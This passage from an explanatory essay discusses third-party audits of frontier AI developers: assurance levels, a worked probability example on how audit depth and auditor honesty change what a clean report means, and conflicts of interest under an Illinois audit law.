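| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examines any system or decision it chooses and monitors continuously | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
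| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Adds hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

When the paper appeared in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. The paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but the paper said early investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

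An invented example shows why the level matters. Suppose 30% of developers have a serious hidden problem, and an auditor never reports a problem that isn't there. If $p$ is the share of developers with a problem and $d$ is the chance that an audit leads to a public report of it, then the chance that a developer with a clean report has a problem anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If a shallow audit that catches 40% of problems finds none, the chance that a problem exists falls from 30% to about 20%. With a deep audit that catches 90%, it falls to about 4%. The published conclusions could be worded identically, so readers who don't know the audit's depth cannot tell which number applies.

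Illinois does not require auditors to state an assurance level. One auditor might read the developer's documents and another might repeat the developer's tests, and both could report substantial compliance. The description of methods in the published report should help readers tell the two audits apart, unless the developer redacts too much of it.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In the earlier case of a company that shows an evaluator four of its six monitoring systems, the auditor would note the missing two and count the unexplained refusal against the company in the audit's conclusion. For the highest assurance levels, they add checks for hidden information, such as a systematic record of how the company used its computing power, which could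 reveal an undisclosed training run.

A sound conclusion can also go out of date quickly. The paper proposes that each conclusion be published with the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguard settings, and be downgraded or flagged when something important changes. Annual audits cannot do this. If a developer released a new model a week after its Illinois audit, the public would still be reading about the old one for most of a year.

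### An auditor whom the company chooses and pays

All of this depends on the auditor reporting what it finds. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to soften a bad report, and the public cannot easily notice because it sees only a summary. In the example above, suppose the deep audit still catches 90% of problems but the auditor reports only half of those it catches. The chance that a developer with a clean report has a serious problem then rises from about 4% to 19%, which is hardly better than after an honest shallow audit, even though the company may have spent a million dollars on deep access.

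Brundage and colleagues largely accept this objection. They say payment should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that favourable findings will bring it more work or continued access. They add that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They wanted research into payment models that don't depend directly on the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than that company to pay.

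The Illinois law, passed six months after the paper, contains only the weaker protection. Developers may not make payment depend on the result, but they choose and pay the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. Compulsory publication makes it harder for a developer to buy several audits and publish only the best, but it can still ask several firms how they would interpret "substantially complied" and hire the most lenient.

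The paper proposes other safeguards for as long as companies pay for their own audits. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and staff who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on an audit of their former employer. Auditors should keep consulting separate from auditing and publish the terms of their contracts.

Auditors should also avoid depending on one client for a material share of their income, often defined in other industries as 10% or 15%. This would be hard in such a small industry. If an auditor's only clients were six frontier developers paying $1 million each, each would provide about 17% of its income. The auditor would need another $4 million of work to bring each developer's share down to 10%. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, but an auditor could then lose a larger share of its income when one client leaves.

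A state could make auditors much less dependent on the developers they audit by collecting the payment itself. Illinois will already charge large developers fees to cover administering its law, so it could add the cost of audits and assign the auditors. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company that the law treats as large 0.2% of its revenue. Developers would need a right to object to an auditor who was incompetent or had ties to a competitor. The state could also have political reasons for preferring a harsh or lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues worry about this kind of influence and would let several governments appoint board members to the body that oversees auditors.

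That body could check auditors' work by having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If it picked just one audit in ten at random, an auditor that softened five reports a year for three years would have a 79% chance ($1 - 0.9^{15}$) of having at least one of them checked. But the second auditor would need the original evidence, and under the Illinois law a developer can forbid the first auditor to keep any.
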